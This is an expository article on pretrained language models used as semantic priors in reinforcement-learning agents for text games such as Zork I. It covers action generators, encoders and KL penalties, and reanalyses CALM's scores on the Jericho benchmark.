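# Pretrained language models as semantic priors in reinforcement-learning agents for text games

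## Text games, reward-trained players and the language prior

A text game, or interactive fiction, is a computer game in which the program prints a description of a place, the player types a short command such as "open mailbox", and the program prints what happened. Students at MIT wrote the best-known example, *Zork*, in 1977, and the company Infocom sold it from 1980 as *Zork I*. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial, error and reward, took up text games in the 2010s because playing them requires both language and long-range planning.

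Most early reward-trained players started with no knowledge of language. Since 2020, researchers have built pretrained language models into the players in several ways. These models are neural networks that have already learned a good deal about language by predicting text from a large body of writing. Researchers hope to give the player knowledge of, for example, what a key is for before it starts training. It is less clear what happens to that knowledge once points begin to shape the player's behaviour. The player may use it or ignore it, or training may destroy it, and the final score can be similar in each case.

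### One room in Zork

*Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a scene from *Zork I*. The observation is a text describing a player who is carrying a brass lantern in a living room. The room has a doorway to the east, a wooden door to the west that appears to be nailed shut, a trophy case and a large oriental rug. The best command is "move rug", which uncovers a closed trap door leading to the underground part of the game.

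The reward is the change in the game's score. *Zork I* has a maximum score of 350. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2020) explains that players earn these points mainly by collecting treasures, with some points for steps along the way. Moving the rug earns no points in itself. A person tries it anyway, because rugs in stories tend to hide things, and doesn't bother to knock on a nailed-up door. A program guided only by the score has no such reason to try the rug rather than the door.

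### The game as a decision process

Researchers usually model a text game as a partially observable Markov decision process, a tuple (S, T, A, O, R, γ). S is the set of states, each of which records everything in the game at one moment, including where each object lies, which doors are locked and what the player holds. A is the set of commands and O the set of observations. The transition function T gives the next state, s′ = T(s, a), and R(s, a) gives the reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The player aims to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards, Σ γᵗ rₜ.

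"Partially observable" means that the player sees the observation o but never the state s. Before the rug moves, the state contains a trap door and the observation does not. In a simpler example from *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018), a player who sees a locked blue chest needs to know whether a blue key turned up earlier, which the current text may not mention. The paper also treats T as a set of transition probabilities. This fits *Zork I* better than a fixed function does, because a thief wanders the dungeon at random and the number of blows needed to kill a monster varies. Rewards are sparse. Côté and colleagues estimate that even a player following an optimal route gets a positive reward only about once every 10 to 20 steps.

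The greatest difficulty is the number of possible commands. *Zork I* recognises 697 words, which allows 697⁴, or about 236 billion, four-word commands. Choosing words at random gives commands like "north a" and "eat troll with egg". An *admissible* action is a command that the game can parse and that changes the game state, and Hausknecht and colleagues suggest that perhaps ten commands qualify at a given step. A full solution uses only a small part of the vocabulary. *Learning to Play Like Humans* (Zhang and Long, 2025) cites a human run that collects all 350 points in 412 steps with 48 verbs and 57 object names.

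### Jericho, its handicap and its score

Much of the research on human-written games uses Jericho, a benchmark that Hausknecht and colleagues built to connect learning agents to 56 text adventures. Jericho extracts command templates, such as "put OBJ in OBJ", from each game's code. *Zork I* has 237 templates, and filling their blanks with words from the game's vocabulary gives about 115 million commands, still far too many to try one by one.

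Jericho can narrow them much further. It saves the game, fills each template with the objects at hand, and tries each resulting command, restoring the saved position afterward. If a command changes the game's internal tree of objects and locations, Jericho adds it to a list. This check misses commands that alter only a hidden variable, though Hausknecht and colleagues call such misses rare. The option to give the agent this list at every step is called the *admissible-action handicap*.

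How much a language prior can contribute depends partly on whether the agent is given the valid-action handicap. The handicap's list of actions already excludes "north a" and much of the other nonsense that knowledge of language would help an agent avoid, so a language model has less to add. Yao and colleagues also object to the handicap on practical grounds, because it needs access to the simulator's internals, which a game outside Jericho may not offer, and runs no faster than GPT-2, the language model they used instead.

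Researchers usually report Jericho results as a *normalised score*, which is the game score divided by that game's maximum, averaged over games. Hausknecht and colleagues report 1.8% for an agent that picks at random from a short list of stock commands, and 6.1% for one that learns to fill in templates. They give 1.7% in the text for the DRRN, the standard learning agent that chooses from the admissible list, but this looks like a misprint because the game-by-game scores in the same paper average about 10%. The DRRN reached 9% on *Zork I*, or about 30 points.

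The normalised score is an imperfect measure of progress. *Deephome* awards a point for every new room, whether or not the room helps to finish the game, while *Adventure* starts the player at 36 points and at first mostly takes points away. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2025) calls built-in scores a weak proxy for advancement and counts labelled checkpoints instead. For a reward-trained agent, though, the score is also the training signal, so the normalised score at least measures what the agent was trained to increase.

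### How the DRRN learns

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN) for games that print a menu of choices. Hausknecht and colleagues adapted it to games with typed input by using the list of admissible commands as the menu. The agent derives its *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, from estimates of *Q-values*. Q(o, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a on seeing observation o and follows its policy from then on.

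The calculation starts with two encoders, which turn text into vectors. He and colleagues fed theirs simple word counts. The Jericho version uses gated recurrent units, small networks that read a text piece by piece and carry a running summary forward. One encoder, f_o, handles the observation (in practice it has separate units for the latest message, the room description and the inventory), and the other, f_a, handles a candidate command. A further small network, g, takes both vectors and returns a single number:

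Q(o, a) = g(f_o(o), f_a(a))

The agent repeats this for every command on the list. It then draws one at random, with probabilities that a softmax function computes from the Q-values:

π(a | o) = exp Q(o, a) / Σ exp Q(o, a′)

where the sum runs over all the candidates a′. Higher values get chosen more often, and lower ones still get an occasional try. After each move the agent stores the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation, and it later learns from random samples of this store. For each sample it reduces the temporal-difference loss:

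L = (r + γ · max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a))²

The first two terms, the reward received and the discounted value of the best command available next, add up to a target. The loss is the squared difference between that target and the old estimate.

Suppose, for example, that the agent has three candidate actions in the living room, with Q-values of 1.2 for "open case", 1.0 for "move rug" and 0.8 for "east". Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 40%, 33% and 27%. The agent samples "move rug" and receives no points. The next observation mentions a trap door, and the highest Q-value there is 5.0, for "open trap door". With γ = 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 4.5, the error is 4.5 − 1.0 = 3.5, and the loss is 3.5² = 12.25. If the update closes a tenth of the gap, the Q-value of "move rug" rises to 1.35. With the other two values unchanged, its probability rises from 33% to 41%, which makes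 it the most likely choice even though it has never earned a point directly.

In a real network the other values would move too, because every command passes through the same encoder. The 5.0 in the example also assumes that the agent had already gone through the trap door to a reward, by guidance or by chance. Until then, no value could flow back to the rug. An untrained agent has nearly equal Q-values everywhere, so with ten admissible commands at each step, it picks "move rug", "open trap door" and "down" in direct succession about once in a thousand attempts, even with the handicap on.

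The encoders start with small random weights and learn only from reward, through a loss that does not refer to what words mean. He et al. illustrate this with a scene in which people in the street suddenly look up in terror. Over 600 training episodes, the vector for the good choice, "Look up", came to align with the vector for the scene, while the vector for walking on regardless turned away from it. They also tested the trained network on paraphrased commands and concluded that it extracts meaning rather than just memorising strings. That conclusion does not carry over easily to Jericho, where agents that read arbitrary codes in place of words have since scored about as well as agents that read the words.

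### What a language model would add

A pretrained language model learns by predicting text rather than from game reward. For each position in a text, it assigns a probability p to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and training lowers −log p for the token the writer used. With enough text, the model learns a good deal of ordinary knowledge, since it would predict badly if it gave "eat" and "open" equal probability before "the chest". The model can also rate a whole command a in a context c by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which gives p(a | c). The DRRN lacks this knowledge. Hausknecht and colleagues note that a person who meets a locked chest looks for a key and expects something useful inside, whereas an artificial agent has no reason to prefer opening the chest to eating it. If p(a | c) already favours opening, the agent can use its trials on commands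 that might make progress. However, p(a | c) still measures what people tend to write, which is different from what the game rewards.

Researchers used language priors in text games before GPT-2 existed. Hausknecht and colleagues report that in 2017 Fulda and colleagues used word2vec, which represents each word as a vector based on the words that appear near it, to find verbs that suit a noun. For "sword" it returned "vanquish", "impale", "duel" and "battle", and their agent tried such verbs first. Other researchers used n-gram models, which count short sequences of words. These models capture common pairings but make little use of the situation in the game. Yao and colleagues compared an n-gram model with CALM, their GPT-2 model fine-tuned on transcripts of human play. For the living room in *Zork*, the n-gram model's suggestions included "lock room" and "knock on door", while CALM's included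 "move rug".

That version of GPT-2 had 117 million parameters, and its results reflect the models of its time. Far larger models now play without any reward training on the game. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 made 37.8% progress on average across 25 Infocom games, and 70.0% when given the original hint booklets. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) found that no model scored above about 75 points in *Zork I*. Some of this performance may come from memorisation. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech warns in IBM's *Classic text games are the new frontier for AI benchmarking* that larger models are more likely to have memorised game data. Remembering a walkthrough is different from using general knowledge about objects such as rugs.

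### Three ways for a prior not to matter

From here on, *semantic prior* means the knowledge of word meanings and sensible actions that an agent gets from a pretrained language model before it receives any reward. An agent with such a prior may still end up no different from one without it.

The prior is *bypassed* when the agent succeeds without using it. If the game always prints the same paragraph for the living room, an agent can easily learn to respond to that string with "move rug" without using its meaning, just as it could learn to press button 4 in room 17. To detect a bypass, an experimenter removes the meaning, for instance by replacing every text with an arbitrary code or the pretrained weights with random ones, and trains the agent again. If the score stays about the same, the agent did not need the prior's knowledge to reach it.

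Knowledge is *overwritten* when training erases it. This can happen only if the reward signal updates the language model's own weights, so it can't happen to a *frozen* model, whose weights stay fixed during reinforcement learning. A high game score is no evidence against overwriting, because the agent may have replaced general knowledge with a few hundred memorised moves. The evidence has to come from outside the game's score, such as from testing how well the model predicts ordinary text, or commands that people typed in other games, before and after reward training. If its predictions have become clearly worse, some knowledge has been lost.

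Reward can also override a prior without changing it, by outweighing it in the choice of action. To detect this, the experimenter compares the probabilities that the language model and the policy give a command in the same situation. Suppose the language model still gives "open case" a much higher probability than "move rug", as it did before training, but the policy nearly always moves the rug. Reward has then overridden the prior, in this case rightly. An agent could settle on a command that any reader would call senseless in the same way, if the game rewarded it.

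These outcomes can follow one another in a single training run. A language model might steer the agent to the trap door in the first hour, and the learned Q-values might later determine its actions so fully that removing the model at the end changes nothing. An experimenter who looked only at final scores would call the prior useless, even though the agent might never have found the cellar without it. Learning curves and the timing of the prior's removal therefore both matter.

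## Theory: what reward can override at each place a language model enters

A pretrained language model can enter a DRRN-style agent at three places. It can supply the list of commands that the agent scores, turn text into the vectors from which the agent computes Q-values, or supply a probability distribution that the agent is penalized for departing from. What reward training can do to the semantic prior depends on the place, and much of the difference follows from the formulas alone.

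Most of the calculations use the same example. An agent is in the living room of *Zork I* and has not yet picked up the lamp. The language model gives "open door" a probability of 0.70, "take lamp" 0.25 and "move rug" 0.05. From earlier play, the agent has learned Q-values of 0 for the first two commands and 1 for "move rug", the command with the lowest probability under the language model.

### A list of candidate commands

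In the arrangement that Yao and colleagues built around CALM, the language model is an *action generator*. It proposes its k most probable commands, and the DRRN learns as before, except that this list, C(o), takes the place of the full set of commands. The change affects both the learning target and the policy:

target = r + γ · max Q(o′, a′), with a′ in C(o′)

π(a | o) = exp Q(o, a) / Σ exp Q(o, a′), with a and a′ in C(o)

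With k = 2, the list holds "open door" and "take lamp". The agent never types "move rug", so it never stores an outcome for that command, and reward cannot correct the command's Q-value. The network could still compute a Q-value for "move rug", but neither formula would use it. Even if the game awarded a thousand times as many points for the treasure under the trap door, the agent would still never type "move rug".

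Omitting a command also lowers the Q-values of the commands that lead to it. In the earlier example, the Q-value of "move rug" tends towards 4.5, so the Q-value of the command that leads from the kitchen into the living room tends towards 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. If the list omits "move rug" and the best remaining command is "open case" at 1.2, the kitchen command's value drops to 1.08, and the agent may learn to avoid the living room. Longer routes are more likely to be missing a necessary command. If a list contains the necessary command 95% of the time, independently at each step, the chance that every command on a 20-step route is listed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

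An omission can be temporary, though. CALM's list depends on the previous observation and command as well as the current observation, so "move rug" might be missing after one command and present after another. The agent permanently loses the command only if it is missing in every context the agent can reach.

With k = 3, all three commands are on the list, and the softmax gives "move rug" a probability of e/(2 + e), or about 0.58, and each of the others about 0.21. The language model affects only which commands are on the list. Its own probabilities aren't used in the calculation, so the result would be the same if it had given the rug 0.70 and the door 0.05. CALM passes a list of 30 candidates to the DRRN in this way, so the DRRN starts with no information about which of them the language model ranked first.

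*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2024) draws the list at random instead. The agent samples k commands from the language model, with repeats allowed, then chooses among them with a softmax over Q-values. An improbable command can therefore still appear on the list. If "move rug" has a probability of 0.05, it appears in 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of five-sample lists. The agent therefore cannot choose it on more than about 23% of its turns in that situation, however high its Q-value. Thirty samples raise this ceiling to about 79%.

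*EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020) gives a general theory of agents that sample a list of N actions from a fixed distribution and take the one with the highest Q-value. It addresses robot control and similar tasks, but its theorems apply to any game small enough for the agent to store a separate value for every state and action. With N = 1, the agent follows the proposal distribution. As N grows, the agent's learned values never decrease. They approach the values of the best policy that uses only actions the distribution can produce, as long as the best of these actions have a probability above some fixed minimum in every state.

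For finite N, the shortfall is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest gap in any state between the best available Q-value and the expected best Q-value among N draws. With γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 9, so a moderate gap at each step can add up to a large loss over a game. In the living room, the gap is 0.77 with five draws and 0.21 with thirty. These results describe values after learning has finished, and a longer list can still slow learning because the agent has more commands to try.

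### The language model as encoder

As an encoder, the language model replaces the small networks f_o and f_a, which the DRRN otherwise trains from scratch. The language model determines only the vector that represents each text, and the agent gets its commands from elsewhere, such as Jericho's admissible-action handicap. Yan and colleagues encode the state and the action with BERT, a language model pretrained partly to fill in missing words, and train a small network on top to turn the result into a Q-value. They freeze BERT's weights to save computation.

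If the agent has seen n different observation-command pairs and the frozen encoder gives each pair its own vector, then some function of the vectors produces exactly the right Q-values for those pairs, whatever those values are. We can construct such a function by choosing a direction in the vector space along which no two of the n vectors share a coordinate. This direction exists because any two vectors rule out only the directions perpendicular to their difference, and finitely many such sets cannot cover all directions. A polynomial of degree at most n − 1 in that coordinate matches all n Q-values, and a large enough neural network can approximate the polynomial as closely as required.

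This argument does not depend on what the texts mean. It would hold even for an encoder that numbered the texts in order of appearance. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (2021) used a similar encoder, which replaced each observation and command with its hash, a code computed from the exact characters. Different texts almost always get different hashes, and the hashes of similar texts are unrelated. A flexible enough agent can therefore represent the same values for texts it has seen, whether it reads hashes or BERT's vectors. Meaning can affect only how fast the agent learns those values and what it does with text it has not seen.

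The argument shows that a fitting function exists, but not that training will find it. A frozen language model may give nearly identical vectors to two long room descriptions that differ only in one sentence about a trap door. To value them differently, the value network's output must change steeply between two close points, which can take a long time to learn. Unrelated hash codes for the two descriptions might even be easier to learn from.

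The argument also assumes that different situations come with different texts. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) gives an example from *Zork I* in which two situations produce the same observation, and only the history shows whether "go down" is right. An encoder that sees only the current text cannot tell them apart, however well it represents meaning. The paper adds a hash of the current location and the latest descriptions of all locations, which gives the agent a memory of the game without any knowledge of words.

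A simplified value network shows how meaning can speed up learning. Let Q be a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, Q(v) = w · v. When the agent finds an error δ in the value of v, training moves the weights by η · δ · v, where η is the step size. The value of any other vector v′ then changes by η · δ · (v · v′), in proportion to the overlap between the two vectors. In the earlier example, one update raised the Q-value of "move rug" by 0.35. If the vectors for "move rug" and "lift carpet" have length 1 and overlap by 0.8, the same update raises the Q-value of "lift carpet" by 0.28 before the agent has tried it. Long random codes have an overlap near zero, so an agent that reads them has to learn the value of "lift carpet" separately.

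An encoder can also give similar vectors to actions with opposite effects. It may well place "open door" and "close door" close together, since they share a noun and a topic, though one makes progress and the other undoes it. A reward for opening the door would then temporarily raise the value of closing it. More play can correct this for texts the agent keeps seeing, but not for texts it first sees in a new game.

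If the encoder is reward-tuned, the temporal-difference loss changes the language model's own weights. This loss depends on the encoder only through the Q-value for each pair of observation and command. Two encoders that produce the same Q-values therefore have the same loss, even if one places "lantern" near "lamp" and the other places it near "troll". If "eat lantern" and "examine rug" both have a value of 0, the loss does not penalise the encoder for giving them similar vectors, although pretraining did penalise such confusions.

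Reward training may therefore erase word meaning. But gradient descent starts from the pretrained weights, so much of the knowledge may survive if small changes are enough to fit the rewards. The formula can't be used to estimate how much, so the loss of meaning, known as semantic degeneration, has to be measured. Yao and colleagues kept CALM's weights fixed during reinforcement learning because they expected tuning to overfit the model to one game and damage its general priors.

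### A penalty for leaving the language model's distribution

A *KL penalty* keeps the language model's ranking and lets reward compete with it. For a policy π and the language model's distribution p, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / p(a))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a single decision with known Q-values, the agent maximises

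J(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log(π(a) / p(a))

where α, a positive number, sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1. A standard way to handle this constraint, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out step by step, is to add a term λ(Σ π(a) − 1) and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

Q(a) − α (log(π(a) / p(a)) + 1) + λ = 0

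Rearranging gives log π(a) = log p(a) + Q(a)/α + c, where c is the same for every command. Taking exponentials then gives the optimal policy:

π*(a) = p(a) exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, with Z = Σ p(a) exp(Q(a)/α)

Setting a derivative to zero does not by itself prove that π* is the best policy, but *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that uses only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. In the present notation, the formula for π* gives Q(a) = α log(π*(a)/p(a)) + α log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives J(π) = α log Z − α KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. The formula predates its use with language models, and Dymetman traces it to control theory work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007).

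In the living room at α = 1, the rug's weight is 0.05 × e, or about 0.136. The weights total 0.70 + 0.25 + 0.136 = 1.086, so the rug's probability is about 0.13. At α = 0.2, the factor e becomes e⁵, about 148, and the probability rises to 0.89.

| Command | Q-value | Language model | α = 1 | α = 0.379 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open door | 0 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| take lamp | 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
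| move rug | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

To compare two commands, divide one probability by the other and take logarithms. Z cancels, leaving

log(π*(a) / π*(b)) = log(p(a) / p(b)) + (Q(a) − Q(b)) / α

The first term comes from the prior and the second from reward. For the rug against the door, the first term is log(0.05/0.70) = −2.64, so the two commands tie when the rug's Q-value exceeds the door's by 2.64α. If the difference in Q-values is 1, they tie at α = 0.379. Because the prior enters through a logarithm, reward can overcome even a very small probability. If the language model gave the rug a probability of one in a million, the commands would tie at a difference of about 13.5α.

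GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two consequences from this log-odds formula. First, two actions with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the prior. In the table, "open door" remains 2.8 times as likely as "take lamp" at every α, even though "move rug" takes most of the probability from both. In a game that awards points rarely, many commands have nearly equal Q-values, so the language model's probabilities still determine the choice among them. Second, when the penalty is as weak as 0.001, a setting they describe as common in tuning language models, the prior has almost no effect wherever rewards differ. A reward difference of 0.1 between two equally probable answers then makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely.

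If the prior gives an action a probability of exactly zero, the optimal policy does too, because zero times any exponential is zero. A language model that spreads probability over every string of tokens never assigns an exact zero, but a truncated version of its distribution can. Yan and colleagues estimate the penalty in one of their agents from five sampled commands, which amounts to giving every other command a prior of zero. Computed exactly, the divergence would then be infinite for any policy that gives those other commands any probability, so this kind of agent depends on how it approximates the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the reversed penalty, KL(p ‖ π), has a different optimum, which can give probability to an action that the prior excludes if that action has a higher reward than any other.

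The same formula connects the penalty with sampled lists. In the living room, 100 commands sampled from the language model will include about 70 copies of "open door", 25 of "take lamp" and 5 of "move rug". A softmax over all 100 entries with α = 1 gives "move rug" a probability of 5e/(95 + 5e), which is again 0.13. Yan and colleagues prove that their sampling rule approaches the KL optimum as the number of samples grows. The repeated entries preserve the language model's ranking, which is lost in a list of the k most probable commands.

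Over a whole game, the penalty also affects the values passed back from later states to earlier ones. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the many-step version, in which the value of a state is V = α log Σ p(a) exp(Q(a)/α) instead of the largest Q-value. In the living room, V is 0.08 at α = 1 and 0.42 at α = 0.2, compared with 1 for an agent without a penalty. A room has a lower value if the language model gives the best command there a low probability. According to *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), shrinking α to zero recovers ordinary value learning, but only over actions with a positive prior.

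The penalties along a route add up. Suppose ten commands lead to a treasure worth 5 points, the language model gives each command a probability of 0.05, and there are no other rewards and no discounting. An agent that follows the route with certainty incurs a penalty of α log 20, or about 3α, at each step and about 30α in total. The treasure outweighs this only if α is below about 0.17. A value of α that lets reward easily correct one unlikely command may still prevent the agent from taking a long series of them.

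*Language Model Adaption for Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Action Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a KL penalty instead of a fixed filter because knowledge from general text may not match a particular game. The method applies the penalty both when the agent estimates Q-values and when it improves its policy. It also uses mutual-information regularisation, which refits the prior to the agent's own behaviour. If the prior is uniform, the penalty favours no command and only encourages the agent to keep its choices varied.

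### How a prior changes the data

A prior can also matter when it doesn't change the best policy. Q-learning with a separate value for each state and action finds the same optimal values under any method of exploration, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink suitably. Under these conditions, a language model that only influenced which commands the agent tried would not change the values the agent eventually learns. But a real agent stops after a limited number of steps and learns only from what it has tried.

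We estimated earlier that an agent choosing at random from ten admissible commands at each step would complete the three-command route under the rug once in a thousand attempts. If it chooses from a list of 30 candidates that includes all three commands, the rate falls to about one in 27,000. A KL-regularised agent with equal Q-values initially follows the language model exactly, because the second term of the log-odds formula is zero. If the language model gives each of the three commands a probability of 0.3, the agent succeeds once in 37 attempts. If it gives each of them 0.05, the agent succeeds once in 8,000, which is worse than choosing at random from the ten admissible commands.

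An encoder offers no such help at the start. Until the agent receives some reward, it cannot tell which vectors are good, so its early choices are close to random whether or not the vectors capture the meaning of the words. The encoder can help only after the first points, when the agent can apply what it has learned to similar texts.

Early discoveries can also determine which of several routes the agent learns. If the language model leads it to one treasure first, the Q-values along that route rise, the softmax makes the same commands more likely, and training may end before the agent tries a better route. A command list can have this effect even when it blocks nothing important. Yao and colleagues suggest that CALM may speed exploration by leaving out commands such as "throw egg at sword", which the game accepts but people never type.

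### What the experiments should find

When a language model supplies the list of candidate commands, the final score should depend on whether the list contains the necessary ones. More training cannot make up for a missing command, but adding it by hand should help. Two language models that propose the same commands in a different order should lead to the same results. Lengthening the list should help up to a point and then slow learning.

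A frozen encoder should matter least when an agent trains for a long time on the same game it is tested on. Replacing the text with arbitrary but distinct codes should then have little effect on the final score, though it may considerably change learning speed and performance on new wording or new games. An encoder tuned on reward might score at least as well as a frozen one on the training game, because training can adjust more weights, but its scores on language tests might fall over the course of training.

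Under a KL penalty, the score should follow the quality of the language model's suggestions when α is large. When α is small, the agent should depart from those suggestions wherever the difference in reward is large enough. Among commands that earn similar rewards, even a fully trained agent should still favor those the language model considers more probable. If the penalty helped only by guiding exploration, removing it late in training should not lower the score.

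## Score comparisons: action generators trained on human transcripts

CALM is a language model that supplies the list of candidate commands. Yao and colleagues paired it with a DRRN, ran the pair on 28 Jericho games, and published the score in every game for the full system and nine variants. The individual scores help in interpreting the averages, because a handful of games account for most of the differences.

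### How CALM proposes commands

ClubFloyd is a group that meets regularly to play interactive fiction. Its members know the genre but often not the particular game, and they make mistakes. Yao and colleagues collected 426 transcripts of these sessions, covering 590 games. They deleted the players' chat, the commands for saving and loading, and any commands the game's parser had rejected. They also spelled out abbreviations such as "x" for "examine". The resulting dataset has 223,527 pairs, each containing a context and the command a person typed next. The context is the current observation, the one before it and the command in between. To test CALM on unfamiliar games, they left out all transcripts of the 28 evaluation games, which reduced the dataset to 193,588 pairs, and kept a tenth of those for validation.

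They then trained the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to predict the human's command, using the same kind of −log p loss as in pretraining. After three passes through the data, the model's most probable command matched the human's in 16% of the validation pairs. A low figure is unsurprising because several commands usually make sense in the same situation.

The figure also doesn't measure how good the commands are. Towle and Zhou (2023), in *Learn What Is Possible, Then Choose What Is Best*, sorted the ClubFloyd commands by type and found that about half of them only move the player or examine something. In transcripts that recorded score changes, players took an average of 18.2 steps per reward, compared with 9.7 in Jericho's walkthroughs, which are command sequences that win the game. CALM therefore learned what experienced players tend to type, including a lot of wandering.

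During play, CALM generates commands by beam search, which extends many partial commands token by token and keeps only the 40 most probable at each stage. The 30 most probable complete commands become the candidates. A small FastText classifier then removes those it classifies as inadmissible, using the game's printed reply rather than the simulator's internals. In *NAIL*, Hausknecht, Loynd and colleagues (2019) trained a similar classifier on 2,042 hand-labelled replies. Their classifier gives "You can't go that way" a success probability of 0 and "The grating opens" 0.9998. In a stretch of *Zork I* printed by Yao and colleagues, between 7 and 14 candidates remain at each step.

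The DRRN chooses among the actions CALM generates. It starts from random weights and trains on each game for a million steps, spread over eight parallel copies of the game. It keeps its best-scoring attempts in a separate memory. CALM stays frozen to protect its general knowledge.

A walkthrough of *Zork I* shows how much CALM's list of commands depends on context. In the living-room scene described earlier, CALM proposes both "move rug" and "turn on lantern". In the walkthrough, the player reaches the same room with different possessions and has just picked up a sword. CALM's 30 commands now include "take rug" and "wear sword", but neither "move rug" nor "push rug". Three commands later, the player has gone down through the trap door, which is worth 25 points, and stands in complete darkness. The walkthrough's next command is "turn on lantern", which is missing from CALM's list, although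 "turn off lamp", "sing" and "shout" are on it. An agent can still get through if it finds an order of play in which CALM proposes each command when it is needed, such as moving the rug before taking the sword and lighting the lantern before going down.

### Scores on 28 games

CALM reached an average normalised score of 9.4%, compared with 5.5% when an n-gram model replaced GPT-2 and 5.6% for NAIL, an agent built largely from hand-written rules. None of these three uses the admissible-action handicap. With the handicap, KG-A2C, which builds a graph of facts from the text and learns to fill in command templates, reached 10.8%, and the DRRN reached 13.0%.

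The 69% improvement claimed in the paper's abstract is a relative gain over NAIL, the previous best model. The absolute gain is 3.8 percentage points. NAIL is an awkward baseline for measuring the effect of a language prior because it already uses one. To decide what to do with an object, it ranks possible commands with a 5-gram model trained on web page titles. The model gives "turn on the light" a log-probability of −7.5 and "turn on the curtain" −12.0, so NAIL tries the light first. NAIL also plays a single episode with no training on the game, whereas CALM's DRRN trained for a million steps on each game. The 69% therefore combines the effect of a better language model with that of reward training.

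The comparison with the other learning agents is fairer in this respect. *Interactive Fiction Game Playing as Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the DRRN baseline also trained for a million steps and KG-A2C for 1.6 million.

The 13.0% for the DRRN is probably too high, though. *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* (Ryu, Fang and colleagues, 2023) lists separate scores for the DRRN and for TDQN, the template-filling agent from the Jericho paper. TDQN did better in four games, *Inhumane*, *Omniquest*, *Snacktime* and *Temple*. In exactly these four, the "DRRN" scores in Yao and colleagues' table equal TDQN's. With the DRRN's own scores, the average over the 28 games falls to 11.4%. That is close to the 10.7% that Hausknecht and colleagues report for 32 games in the 2019 version of the Jericho paper. The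 later version gives 1.7%, apparently a misprint. If this is right, CALM trails the handicapped DRRN by 2 percentage points rather than 3.6.

Three games account for CALM's entire lead over NAIL. CALM scored 289.7 to NAIL's 136.9 in *Detective* (out of 360), 25.7 to 0.6 in *Inhumane* (out of 90), and 19.4 to 0 in *Snacktime* (out of 50). Over the other 25 games, CALM averaged 4.6% and NAIL 4.7%. Similarly, CALM beat both handicapped agents, the DRRN and KG-A2C, in eight games, but outside the same three games its margin was less than one percentage point each time.

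Yao and colleagues suggest that CALM scores higher because it leaves out admissible but useless commands, or because it sometimes proposes useful ones that Jericho's check misses. The first explanation fits *Detective* well. The n-gram version scored 284.3 there, almost as much as GPT-2, while the DRRN scored 197.8 with the full admissible list. A short list of ordinary commands seems to be enough for this game, and GPT-2's knowledge adds little. But GPT-2 must be supplying more than word counts can in *Inhumane* and *Snacktime*, where the n-gram version scored 1.7 and 0.

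CALM's failures are just as concentrated. It scored nothing in *Acorncourt*, *Adventureland*, *Pentari* and *Temple*, where the DRRN scored 10, 20.6, 27.2 and about 7.5. These four games lower CALM's 28-game average by about 4 points relative to the DRRN's, which is more than its whole deficit. The clearest case is *Pentari*, where KG-A2C earned 50.7 of the 70 points and CALM earned none in any variant.

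CALM seems to judge commands only slightly worse in *Pentari* than in other games. When Towle and Zhou gave it the valid commands and asked for the most probable one, it picked the walkthrough's command 34.7% of the time, compared with 37.1% over nine games. But there are only about five valid commands per step, so guessing would succeed about 19% of the time. The test also supplies the commands, whereas in play CALM must generate them. A likely explanation is that some command needed to reach the first reward never appears among the 30, in which case no amount of training could help. Adding the walkthrough's commands to the list by hand would show whether this is right.

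### The ablations, game by game

Yao and colleagues changed one part of CALM at a time. They ran the standard and n-gram versions five times on each game, but most other variants only once.

| Generator | Runs | Average | *Detective* | *Inhumane* | *Snacktime* | *Zork I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CALM, 30 candidates | 5 | 9.4% | 289.7 | 25.7 | 19.4 | 30.4 |
| n-gram model | 5 | 5.5% | 284.3 | 1.7 | 0 | 24.8 |
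| No pretraining | 1 | 6.8% | 288.2 | 0 | 0 | 11.3 |
| 20% of transcripts | 1 | 8.1% | 289.3 | 20.2 | 0 | 22.8 |
| 50% of transcripts | 1 | 8.4% | 289.6 | 22.4 | 7.8 | 27.4 |
| 10 candidates | 1 | 5.6% | 289.8 | 8.4 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 20 candidates | 1 | 9.6% | 289.5 | 30.0 | 19.3 | 31.4 |
| 40 candidates | 1 | 9.2% | 290.0 | 21.7 | 20.1 | 29.1 |
| Random choice from the list | 1 | 1.8% | 40.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

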